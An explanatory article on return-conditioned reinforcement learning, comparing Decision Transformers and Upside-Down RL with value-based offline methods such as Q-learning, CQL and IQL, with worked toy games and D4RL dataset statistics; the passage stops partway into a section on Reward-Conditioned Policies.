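# Asking an agent for a chosen score: return-conditioned Decision Transformers and fixed-policy reinforcement learning

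## What it means to ask an agent for a given score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act from numerical feedback. The agent works in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a model of a patient. At each step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$, meaning its situation at that moment, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then issues a reward $r_t$, which is just a number, and moves to a new state. An episode is one complete run: one game, one walk, one course of treatment. The total reward over an episode of $T$ steps is its return:

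$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up, but a request for a score normally concerns the plain total.

A policy gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual goal as learning a policy that maximises the expected return. Training toward that goal normally produces a fixed policy, with no input that lets an operator request a different level of performance afterwards. Value-based methods, which estimate the expected return of each action and favour the action with the highest estimate, usually produce a fixed policy too.

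A return-conditioned policy has one more input. The operator names a target return before the episode starts, and the same trained network should play poorly when the target is low and well when it is high. The Decision Transformer is the best-known example: a sequence model that predicts the next action from the recent past and from the reward still to be collected. That remaining amount is the return-to-go. At run time it equals the target minus whatever the agent has earned so far:

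$$\hat{R}_t = R^{\text{target}} - (r_1 + \dots + r_{t-1})$$

If the agent follows the request exactly, the return-to-go is zero when the episode ends.

Nearly all work on such requests is in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot try anything out. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) list robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as fields where learning from existing records would be valuable. An offline agent asked for a return of 40 has only the recorded episodes that earned about 40 as examples of that return. The return coverage of a request is how often the requested return occurs in the records, starting from the agent's current situation, and it can be zero.

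### Why anyone would want less than the maximum

Games are the clearest case, because an opponent that always plays at full strength is little use to a beginner. A tutoring program that practises against a pupil has the same problem. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) adds two more examples, simulated crowds and computer animation. A crowd looks and behaves wrongly if every member is equally capable. In animation, if the reward is forward speed, the same model should produce walking when given a low target and running when given a high one.

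Developers can already get weaker agents in other ways. They can change the reward function and retrain the agent for each level they need, which is slow. They can also save copies of the agent during training and use an early one. Tanaka and colleagues argue that developers can't tell how good such a copy is without running it in the real environment, which is often hard.

Medicine offers a more serious reason to ask for a chosen score. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want a treatment policy that a clinician can set to be more cautious or more aggressive, and they test one on EpiCare, a simulated treatment benchmark. In EpiCare, remission earns a reward, an adverse event brings a penalty of the same size, and treatments and symptoms reduce the return at every step. An agent could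 therefore meet a low target either by treating too cautiously or by harming patients, and the return alone would not show which. In the simulation, the lower of two targets did lead to fewer adverse events, probably in part because the policy that generated the recorded treatment data avoided high-risk treatments.

A target return specifies only the total reward, not how the agent earns it, and this also affects behavior in harmless settings. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) found that a simulated runner moved faster under high targets and more cautiously under low ones, as an animator would want. The runner also put off earning its reward until late in the episode.

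### A game with two steps

A game small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. It has two steps, and at each step the player takes 0, 1 or 3 points. The state is just the number of the step. There are nine ways to play and six possible returns:

| Return | Ways to get it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 1 | 0 + 1, 1 + 0 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 3 | 0 + 3, 3 + 0 |
| 4 | 1 + 3, 3 + 1 |
| 6 | 3 + 3 |

A policy that aims for the highest return only has to learn to take 3 at both steps, but a policy that accepts requests must adjust its second move to what it has already scored. Suppose the operator asks for 4. If the player takes 3 first, the return-to-go drops to 1, and the right second move is to take 1. If the player takes 1 first, the right second move is to take 3. If the player takes 0 first, the request can no longer be met, because 4 points remain and the last step offers at most 3. The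 state at step two is the same in all three cases and only the return-to-go differs, so a network whose output depends little on the return-to-go will make the same second move regardless.

If an agent is asked for a score of 5 in a task where no single episode can return 5, its policy can still average 5 by scoring 4 in half its episodes and 6 in the other half. Each episode misses the target by one point, so whether the agent has followed the request depends on whether the target applies to each episode or to the average.

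Suppose the agent must learn offline, from records that contain only 3 + 0 and 0 + 3. Every recorded return is 3, so the records contain no example of a return of 6. Yet they contain the moves that 6 requires, in the opening of one episode and the ending of the other. Fu and colleagues call this recombination stitching. Their example is an agent that has seen a path from A to B and another from B to C, and works out how to get from A to C. There is no particular reason to expect stitching from a model that has only learned which actions went with which returns, since in neither record did the player have 6 points still to collect.

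### How to tell whether an agent follows

In the standard test, a sweep, the experimenter picks a series of target returns, runs many episodes at each, and plots achieved return against requested return. If the agent always achieves the return requested, the points lie on the diagonal. A flat line means that the request has no effect on the achieved return.

Research groups run the sweep differently, which affects how to read their results. On simulated robots, Tanaka and colleagues use seven evenly spaced targets, from the bottom 5% of recorded returns to the top 5%. They run 100 episodes per target on each of three separately trained models, and never ask for a return beyond those in the data. Pei and colleagues remove the best episodes from the data and deliberately set some targets above the highest remaining return. Yang and Zhang raise the target in steps of 100 points of return and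 run 30 episodes at each.

The original Decision Transformer paper contains a sweep too. Chen and colleagues reported that requested and achieved returns were "highly correlated" on every task, and that on some, such as the video game Pong, they matched almost perfectly. Correlation is a weak standard, though. It records whether achieved returns rise in step with requests, and it is blind to how far off they are. Two other measures capture the size of the miss. Mean absolute error averages the distance between request and result:

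$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| R^{\text{achieved}}_j - R^{\text{target}}_j \right|$$

Root mean squared error squares each distance, averages the squares and takes the root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( R^{\text{achieved}}_j - R^{\text{target}}_j \right)^2}$$

Tanaka and colleagues and Pei and colleagues report absolute error, while Yang and Zhang report root-mean-square error (RMSE). Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so RMSE is never smaller than mean absolute error (MAE) on the same results. Pei and colleagues and Yang and Zhang call the gap between the requested and achieved scores "alignment error". The term has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values, and "target error" is a plainer name.

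Three invented models, each asked for 20, 50 and 80, show how the measures come apart:

| Model | Achieved when asked for 20, 50, 80 | Correlation | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 60, 70 | 1.00 | 16.7 | 19.1 |
| B | 25, 45, 85 | 0.98 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 50, 50, 50 | undefined | 20.0 | 24.5 |

Model A has a perfect correlation, but a request for a beginner's score of 20 produces a 50. Model B has a slightly lower correlation and misses by only 5 each time. Model C scores 50 whatever the request, yet its mean absolute error is not much worse than A's because 50 is in the middle of the range. The plot against the diagonal shows whether a model responds far too little, which may not be clear from the correlation alone, or not at all, even if its error looks similar to that of a model that does respond.

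The error also depends on when the scores are averaged. Tanaka and colleagues define their error for each episode, so the coin-flipping player in the two-step game would have an error of 1 when asked for 5. Yang and Zhang use a formula with one achieved score per target, which suggests that they average the 30 episodes first. If so, the same player's error would be 0. The choice matters little unless scores for the same target vary widely.

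### The D4RL recordings

Most of the evidence on requested returns comes from D4RL, the collection of offline datasets that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Its most popular part contains recordings of simulated robots learning to move: HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner; Hopper, which has one leg; and Walker2d, which has two. Many papers also use Ant, which has four. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the task as running as fast as possible without falling, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. Yang and Zhang explain that the reward at each step in HalfCheetah is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so asking for a given return is close to asking for a given speed.

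Raw returns differ a lot between bodies, so Fu and colleagues put them on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

An agent that moves at random gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Scores below 0 and above 100 can occur.

Each body has several datasets, and researchers in this area repeatedly use three of them. To make the medium dataset, Fu and colleagues trained an agent, stopped the training early, and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. Medium-replay contains everything the agent did while training to that level, including its poor early attempts. Medium-expert mixes medium and expert recordings in equal parts.

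The names say little about which returns an agent will find inside. *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) gives the following statistics on the D4RL scale:

| Dataset | Episodes | Average score | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 1,000 | 41 | 0 to 45 |
| hopper-medium | 2,186 | 44 | 10 to 100 |
| walker2d-medium | 1,190 | 62 | 0 to 92 |
| ant-medium | 1,202 | 80 | −5 to 107 |
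| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 202 | 27 | −3 to 42 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 1,801 | 17 | 1 to 99 |

Chen and colleagues describe the medium agent as scoring about a third of the expert's level, but the averages here run from 41 to 80. For the missing walker2d-medium-replay, *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) lists an average raw return of 683 and a best of 4,132, which come to roughly 15 and 90 on the D4RL scale. (That paper counts 2,041 episodes in hopper-medium-replay rather than 1,801, so the two tables do not agree everywhere.)

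Returns in the halfcheetah-medium dataset range from 0 to 45, but *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* (2022) describes them as very concentrated, like a bell curve with a small variance. A model trained on this dataset learns almost entirely from episodes that score near 41. It has few examples of a score of 20 and none of 80, so it would not be surprising if the score it achieved barely changed as the requested score varied.

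*Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) plotted the returns and found that they spread much more widely in medium-replay data. The distribution is still lopsided. Hopper-medium-replay returns reach 99 but average 17, so most episodes are poor and the model has few examples of high returns to learn from. Medium-expert returns form two peaks, one from each source. For HalfCheetah, the medium episodes average a raw return of 4,770 and the expert episodes 10,656. A request for 8,000 falls between the peaks, so the model has to interpolate between two quite different ways of running.

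These ranges also affect how large an error looks. Yang and Zhang measure error on the D4RL scale, where a miss of 9 points is a fifth of the range of returns in halfcheetah-medium-replay (45 points) but less than a tenth of the range in hopper-medium-replay (98 points). Tanaka and colleagues rescale each dataset so that their lowest target is 0 and their highest is 100, because the level an agent can reach varies so much between datasets.

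## Q-learning: why value-based training usually ends in one policy

You can't sweep the target return for a value-based agent trained on the D4RL recordings, because the agent has no input for one. Maximizing the score is built into both its value estimates, which are based on the best possible play later on, and its choice of the action with the highest estimate.

### Q-learning by hand

The Q-function of a policy $\pi$, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*$, is the same quantity for an agent that plays as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

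$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the environment. With $\gamma = 1$, the values are undiscounted totals of reward. No reward remains after the last step, so the maximum there is zero. A greedy policy takes the highest-valued action in every state, and if it uses the values of $Q^*$, no other policy has a higher expected return.

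Q-learning starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them one recorded move at a time:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each correction. In the two-step game, the player takes 0, 1 or 3 points at each step. The game involves no luck, so it is safe to set $\eta = 1$, which makes each update replace the old estimate. Suppose the records contain every move at both steps, all estimates start at zero, and one pass updates each of the six estimates once, starting with those for step one.

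| | Step one: take 0, 1, 3 | Step two: take 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| After one pass | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 |
| After two passes | 3, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 3 |

In the second pass, the estimated value of every first move rises by 3, because the best second move is now worth 3. Further passes change nothing. The greedy agent takes 3, then 3 again, and scores 6.

A request for 4 has nowhere to enter. The update contains a reward and a maximum, and the greedy rule contains another maximum. It's true that there is a 4 in the table, and an operator could override the greedy rule and pick the move with that value. Taking 1 and then the move worth the remaining 3 does score 4. But the trick fails for a request of 2, since no first move has a value of 2: every first-step value assumes that the agent will take 3 next. (Value-based agents that accept a target do exist, but they need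 more than a table of best-case values.)

Policy-gradient methods, the other large family in reinforcement learning, have no greedy step. They adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises its expected return $J$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, A(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \,\right]$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the value of an action minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state, so training makes better-than-average actions more likely. The result is again usually one policy trained to maximise return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats Q-learning and policy gradients as different ways of solving the same class of optimisation problem.

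### Offline methods keep the maximum

Taking the maximum over estimated values is risky when an agent learns from a fixed set of records. Suppose no record shows a player taking 1 at step two, and the network estimates that this move is worth 5. If the maximum uses that estimate, taking 3 first looks worth 8 in a game whose highest score is 6. An agent that could play the game would try the move and discover its actual value, but an offline agent can't, so its greedy policy will favor actions whose values the network has overestimated.

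Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, countered this with a penalty. Their training loss is, in outline:

$$\alpha \Big( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)] \Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Bellman error})^2$$

The Bellman error is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The penalty lowers the value estimates of actions that the learned policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is on average no higher than its true value. With this method, Kumar and colleagues often got two to five times the return of earlier methods, especially on data that mixed several kinds of behaviour.

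Implicit Q-Learning avoids asking about unrecorded actions at all. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replaced the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that gives extra weight to high values. An expectile of 0.5 is the ordinary mean, and as the setting approaches 1 the result approaches the highest value among the recorded actions. If the three second moves in the game are equally common in the records, the value of step two comes out as follows:

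| Expectile | Value of step two |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.85 |
| 0.9 | 2.55 |
| 0.99 | 2.95 |

*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which builds on Implicit Q-Learning, gives 0.7 as the typical expectile. At this setting, the first moves are worth 1.85, 2.85 and 4.85. These values are lower than 3, 4 and 6 but rank the moves in the same order, so a low expectile doesn't produce a mediocre player here.

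Kostrikov and colleagues then train the policy to copy recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$. When $\beta$ is zero, the policy simply imitates the records. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes $\beta$ as interpolating between the recorded policy and the greedy one.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made a simpler change. They took TD3, an existing algorithm that trains a policy network to choose high-valued actions, and added a term for imitation. The resulting method, TD3+BC (the BC stands for behaviour cloning, or plain imitation), maximises

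$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2$$

where $a$ is the recorded action. A small $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to the records, and a large one gives more weight to value.

All of these settings are fixed during training, so changing one means training again. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that existing offline agents can act only with a fixed degree of caution, even when events show that it was the wrong one. Even if a setting could be changed at run time, it would not let a user request a particular score. At the imitation end of the TD3+BC setting, the agent should score about as well as the recorded policy, which is around 41 for halfcheetah-medium, so no value of the setting corresponds to a target score of 20.

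In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) make conservative value estimates less pessimistic by using several recorded steps in each update instead of one. They aim to raise the score on D4RL, not to let a user choose which score the agent gets.

### Getting a weaker agent anyway

Retraining with a different reward works, but somebody has to find the right reward. Halving every reward in the two-step game only halves the values, and the agent still takes 3 twice. To get a score of 4, the developer could subtract 2.5 points for taking 3 at step two, so that taking 3 and then 1 is the best play. For HalfCheetah, whose reward is mostly forward speed, a reward that peaks at a moderate speed would probably work. Tanaka and colleagues complain that this approach requires a new training run for every level.

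Earlier checkpoints, the saved copies of the agent, are less dependable. In the hand-worked example, no checkpoint reliably scores 4. Before the first pass all moves tie, and after it the agent already plays 3 + 3, although its first-step values are still wrong. On larger problems, agents do pass through intermediate scores, but offline training makes these hard to use. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of offline agents, unlike that of agents trained online, varied surprisingly widely from one episode to the next and between evaluations late in training. This held even for TD3+BC, whose policy involves no randomness. An operator who picks a checkpoint for its average score may get a quite different score in the next episode.

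Adding noise needs no retraining. The agent plays greedily most of the time and picks a random move with some fixed probability. A smoother version samples each action with a probability that depends on its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/T)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/T)}$$

$T$ is the sampling temperature. This is an ordinary way for a value-based agent to act. The agents in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) do so with a temperature set by training.

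In the two-step game a very high temperature makes all moves equally likely, for an average return of 2.7. As the temperature falls towards zero, the average climbs to 6. An operator who wants 4 can get it as an average, with a temperature of about 2.4 or with random moves 60% of the time. The individual episodes look like this:

| Return | Random move 60% of the time | Temperature 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
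| 0 | 4% | 3% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 24% | 19% |
| 4 | 24% | 29% |
| 6 | 36% | 34% |

Under both schemes the most common score is 6, and fewer than a third of episodes return 4. After taking 3 first, the player needs a 1 to reach 4, but at this temperature it takes another 3 58% of the time, because the second choice doesn't depend on the score so far. Implicit Q-Learning can produce the same mixture. If all moves are equally common in the records, $\beta$ is equivalent to $1/T$, and a $\beta$ of 0.42 gives an average score of 4.

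Two steps are too few for a fair test. Over a thousand steps, much of the luck should average out, so a running robot's total score might stay close to its mean, provided the noise doesn't make it fall over. The operator would still have to find by trial which temperature gives which score, and offline learning is supposed to avoid such trials.

Some newer methods offer a more refined control at run time. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that virtually every offline algorithm has a setting for closeness to the recorded policy, and that it is hard to tune without trying the agent out. They made it an input. During training the policy receives a random number between 0 and 1, which sets the balance between imitation and reward. The user starts at 0, where the agent should behave as the old controller did, and raises the number for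 as long as the results are acceptable. (Their method learns a simulator from the data and uses no value function, but the same setting appears in value-based methods.)

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, get similar control from one trained network. The network learns both the recorded policy and a version restricted to good actions, and a guidance weight $w$ combines them at run time. In effect, the agent multiplies each action's probability under the recorded policy by $f(A)^w$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here $A$ is the action's advantage and $f$ is a function that increases with it, so a larger $w$ moves the agent further from the recorded policy and towards high-value actions. Performance generally rose with $w$ up to a point, then broke down, but no formula links a weight to a score. The offline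 experiments counted an action as good if its advantage was at least zero, so in theory $w$ should have made no difference, yet varying it still helped.

*Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2025) adds adjustable guidance to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, by exaggerating the difference between the normal policy and one that ignores the state. On two simple balancing and swinging tasks, stronger guidance raised returns. Simulated walkers and humanoids did best with mild guidance and got worse with stronger settings. An operator can use guidance to tune an agent, but turning it up to get a weaker opponent would mean relying on the agent's instability.

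### Value functions with an extra input

Value-based training can produce more than one policy if the Q-function takes inputs besides the state and action. Researchers have added several such inputs, and each lets an operator change the agent's behaviour without retraining.

The best-known extra input is a goal. Universal value function approximators, which Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015, estimate $Q(s,a,g)$, the value of an action for reaching goal $g$. In the experiments of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, an agent moves boxes around a grid, and the goal is a picture of the grid with every box in its desired place. The operator can choose any arrangement, and the agent tries to reach it as well as it can. Changing the goal changes the task, but the agent still aims for maximum performance. A total return isn't normally part of the state, so it can't serve as a goal. A developer could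 make "finish on 4" a goal by adding the running score to the state, but the result would already be a value-based agent with a target return.

Another input is a set of weights over several objectives, such as speed and energy use. The network in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adapts the goal-conditioned design by taking these weights as input and returning one value per objective. Training uses each example twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn from those seen before, so that the network doesn't forget earlier preferences. *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data* (2023) takes a similar approach with fixed records, which need not include examples of every preference a user might later set.

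It is tempting to use such weights as an indirect volume control, turning up the cost of effort until the score drops to the level wanted. The two-step game shows why this can fail. Let taking $a$ points cost $a^2$ units of effort, and let the agent maximise points minus $w$ times effort. The best move is then the same at both steps:

| Weight on effort | Best move | Return in points |
|---|---|---|
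| Below 0.25 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score jumps from 6 to 2. At a weight of exactly 0.25, moves 1 and 3 tie, and an agent that broke ties at random would sometimes score 4, but no weight makes 4 the best result. The operator sets how much effort counts against points, and the agent still maximises the sum.

A third possibility is to vary the agent's attitude to risk. Implicit quantile networks, introduced by Dabney and colleagues in 2018, estimate the distribution of returns that might follow an action, while an ordinary Q-function estimates only the average. At run time the operator can have the agent rank actions by, say, the average of their worst quarter of outcomes. A cautious setting may well lower the average score in a game of chance. But the agent still chooses the best action according to a risk measure, and the measure makes no difference in a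 game without chance. In the two-step game, every risk level leads to 3 + 3.

Hong and colleagues condition on a different sort of uncertainty, which comes from having too few records. Their Q-function takes a confidence level $\delta$ and returns the largest number $q$ for which

$$\Pr\left[\, Q^*(s,a) \ge q \,\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

A small $\delta$ gives a pessimistic estimate, and the agent can adjust $\delta$ during an episode if events turn out better or worse than it predicted. This approach outperformed earlier conservative methods on Atari games. The safety margin shrinks as the number of recorded examples of an action grows, so with plentiful data every confidence level gives the same greedy policy. By choosing $\delta$, the operator sets how far the agent trusts limited evidence about the maximum.

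### What the maximum is good for

The maximum that prevents us from requesting a score of 4 also lets Q-learning stitch episodes together. In the earlier example, the records contain only 3 + 0 and 0 + 3. In the first pass, Q-learning assigns a value of 3 to taking 3 at step two. In the second pass, it adds this to the opening 3 of the other episode, for a total of 6. The greedy agent then scores 6, although no recorded episode scores more than 3.

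A Monte Carlo learner, which uses the full return of each recorded episode in place of the maximum, would value both opening moves at 3. It would get a return of 6 only if it happened to break the tie the right way. Q-learning is a temporal-difference method, which means it updates each estimate using the estimate at the next step. The standard view is that this makes stitching possible.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues give reason to doubt that the difference is so sharp. They point out that in most realistic tasks, two recorded paths never pass through exactly the same state, so stitching depends on the network giving similar values to similar states. They trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a board and tested them on moves between diagonal quarters. Monte Carlo agents could also stitch to some extent. Temporal-difference agents did slightly better, but network size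 mattered much more than the choice of method. Even temporal-difference agents could fail when they had to coordinate several boxes. These agents practised in the environment and pursued goals, so the result may not carry over to offline agents with a target return.

On offline data, the advantage of value-based methods has been clearer. AntMaze is a group of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze, and success requires joining parts of poor episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods without repeated value updates did very badly there, while Implicit Q-Learning did better than the previous best method. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) compared TD3+BC and Implicit Q-Learning with the Decision Transformer and a simpler return-conditioned model. The two value-based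 methods scored higher on most of the datasets, by the widest margin on AntMaze.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also worked out what each approach needs to find the best policy. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, Q-learning needs records that cover the relevant states and actions. A return-conditioned model also needs an almost deterministic environment, a target that the recorded returns cover, and an operator who knows which target to set. Covering the target return can take a very large amount of data. In a task they constructed with no randomness, the number of records needed grows tenfold with every two extra steps, because good complete episodes become so rare. Q-learning avoids this problem because it can learn from good individual moves even when no recorded episode is good as a whole.

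One experiment tested this with a dot that moved on a plane, earning 1 per step inside a goal region and losing 1 per step in a ring around it. Most of the recorded random walks that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were very rare, and return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, these models did well, though not as well as Implicit Q-Learning.

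These guarantees weaken once a neural network replaces the table. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe current deep value-based methods as often unstable and hard to debug, and the theory for them rests on less intuitive assumptions about what the network can represent. One exception to their results favoring value-based methods was a robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations, where TD3+BC was highly unstable and the Decision Transformer beat Implicit Q-Learning. With 5,000 expert episodes of the same task, the value-based methods recovered.

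## From Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning to the Decision Transformer

A Q-function takes a situation and an action and outputs a return. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed swapping the action and the return, so that the network takes a situation and a desired return and outputs an action. The method is called Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning (UDRL) because of this swap.

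The operator's instruction, which Schmidhuber calls a command, states how much reward to collect and in how many steps. Any stretch of past behaviour is an example of obeying some command, so nobody has to supply special demonstrations. Suppose an agent wandered for 20 steps and happened to earn 7 points. Its actions correctly demonstrate "get 7 points in 20 steps", even if a good player would have earned 50. An episode of 1,000 steps contains about half a million pairs of start and end steps, and each pair yields a command and a correct first action.

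Training is then ordinary supervised learning. The network takes the situation and the command as input and learns to reproduce the recorded action. The method needs no Bellman equation or discount factor, and it never takes a maximum over actions.

### A table with four states

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. They define what the network should learn by counting. Let $N(s, d, h)$ be the number of recorded segments that start in state $s$, last $h$ steps and earn $d$ in total, and let $N_a(s, d, h)$ be the number of those that begin with action $a$. The ideal "behaviour function" is the fraction

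$$B(a \mid s, d, h) = \frac{N_a(s, d, h)}{N(s, d, h)}$$

Their example is a toy environment with four states. Episodes start in $s_0$ or $s_1$ and end in $s_2$ or $s_3$. Action $a_1$ leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and earns 2 points, $a_2$ leads from $s_0$ to $s_2$ and earns 1, and $a_3$ leads from $s_1$ to $s_3$ and loses 1. Only three different episodes are possible: $a_2$ alone, $a_1$ followed by $a_3$, and $a_3$ alone. Cutting them into segments gives four commands:

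| State | Desired return | Steps | Action | Matching segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 2 | 1 | $a_1$ | the first step of $a_1, a_3$ |
| $s_0$ | 1 | 1 | $a_2$ | the whole of $a_2$ |
| $s_0$ | 1 | 2 | $a_1$ | the whole of $a_1, a_3$ |
| $s_1$ | −1 | 1 | $a_3$ | $a_3$, in either episode |

An agent in $s_0$ that is asked for 1 point should take $a_2$ if it has one step and $a_1$ if it has two, so the right action depends on the number of steps as well as the return. The table has no row for a request for 3 points from $s_0$, and the fraction is zero over zero. If $a_2$ earned 2 points instead of 1, a request for 2 points in one step would match two segments, and the table would give $a_1$ and $a_2$ probability one half each.

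If the environment involves no luck, an agent that acts on such a table fulfils every command in it. If the table gives an action a positive probability, at least one recorded segment began with that action and earned exactly the requested amount. Without luck, the agent reaches the same next state as the recording did, so the table also has a row for what remains of the command. The same reasoning applies at every later step, until the time runs out and nothing remains to collect. The argument fails when luck is involved, because the agent may not reach the state that the recording did. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines how return-conditioned models fail for this reason.

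Real tasks have far too many states for a table, so a neural network has to generalize from the cases the agent has seen. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an agent that has hit a ball a few times and seen how fast it flew. The agent should be able to work out that a higher speed needs a harder hit. That's a reasonable hope, but the argument above doesn't guarantee it.

### Changing the command after training

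UDRL was originally an online method, in which the agent gathers its own experience. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, the agent first trains on some random episodes. It then picks a few of its best episodes, computes the mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$ of their returns, and sets target returns between $M$ and $M + S$. It adds the episodes it generates while pursuing these targets to the training data and repeats the cycle.

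To push the agent towards high scores, they kept only the best episodes, 600 of them in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They acknowledge that this may leave the agent unable to reliably follow requests for low returns by the end of training, because it saw examples of those only at the start. Schmidhuber had pointed out the same risk.

So they checked whether a trained agent still responded to the target or had settled into one high-scoring policy. They gave a LunarLander agent a series of target returns and averaged its actual returns over 100 episodes for each target. Requested and achieved returns had a correlation of about 0.98, even though most of the agent's later training used episodes with returns near the maximum.

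Other agents followed their targets less reliably. Two agents were trained on a variant of LunarLander that delivers all the reward at the end, with only the random seed differing between them. One followed its targets, but the other scored above 200, the level that counts as solving the task, for most targets and dropped lower only when the target was very low. In TakeCover, a game of dodging fireballs that pays 1 point for every step survived, returns under 200 were impossible. Higher targets mostly made the scores more variable, without raising the average much.

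Later work on UDRL supports the worry about forgetting. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) added a third part to the command, so that the operator could ask for less than, exactly or more than a given return. (Schmidhuber had suggested the "more than" version.) They first tried a one-step game with six levers, where lever 1 gives 1 point, lever 2 gives 2, and so on. When asked for less than 5 points, the agent mostly pulled lever 4 and neglected the lower levers, which also satisfied the command. They suspect that its memory of 100 episodes had filled up with high returns. In their next task, CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they kept every episode. Exact requests produced roughly the right return, falling a little short near the top of the range, while "less than" requests produced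 returns far below the limit.

Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025) addressed the imbalance in *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*. Their network takes a desired return and outputs the weights of a complete policy network. They sorted the stored policies into buckets by return so that the training time spent on each return level didn't depend on how many policies were stored at that level. On three simulated control tasks, the achieved returns closely tracked the requested ones.

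Forgetting is not the only way to lose control of the score. Srivastava and colleagues found it extremely difficult to train plain networks that received the state and the command side by side, as one list of numbers. Such a network can give the command very small weights and still reduce its error, especially early in training, when the agent's experience has little variety. Their remedy was to multiply. In the simpler of their two designs, the first layer computes

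$$y = f(Vs + q) \odot \sigma(Uc + p)$$

where $s$ is the state, $c$ is the command, $U$, $V$, $p$ and $q$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1, so the command turns each feature of the state up or down. This makes the command harder to ignore but not impossible, since a network could still learn gates that hardly move when $c$ changes.

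### Reward-Conditioned Policies

At almost the same time, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed a very similar method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, starting from the usual aim of maximising return. They observed that a mediocre episode, though useless for showing an agent how to maximise return, is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre score.

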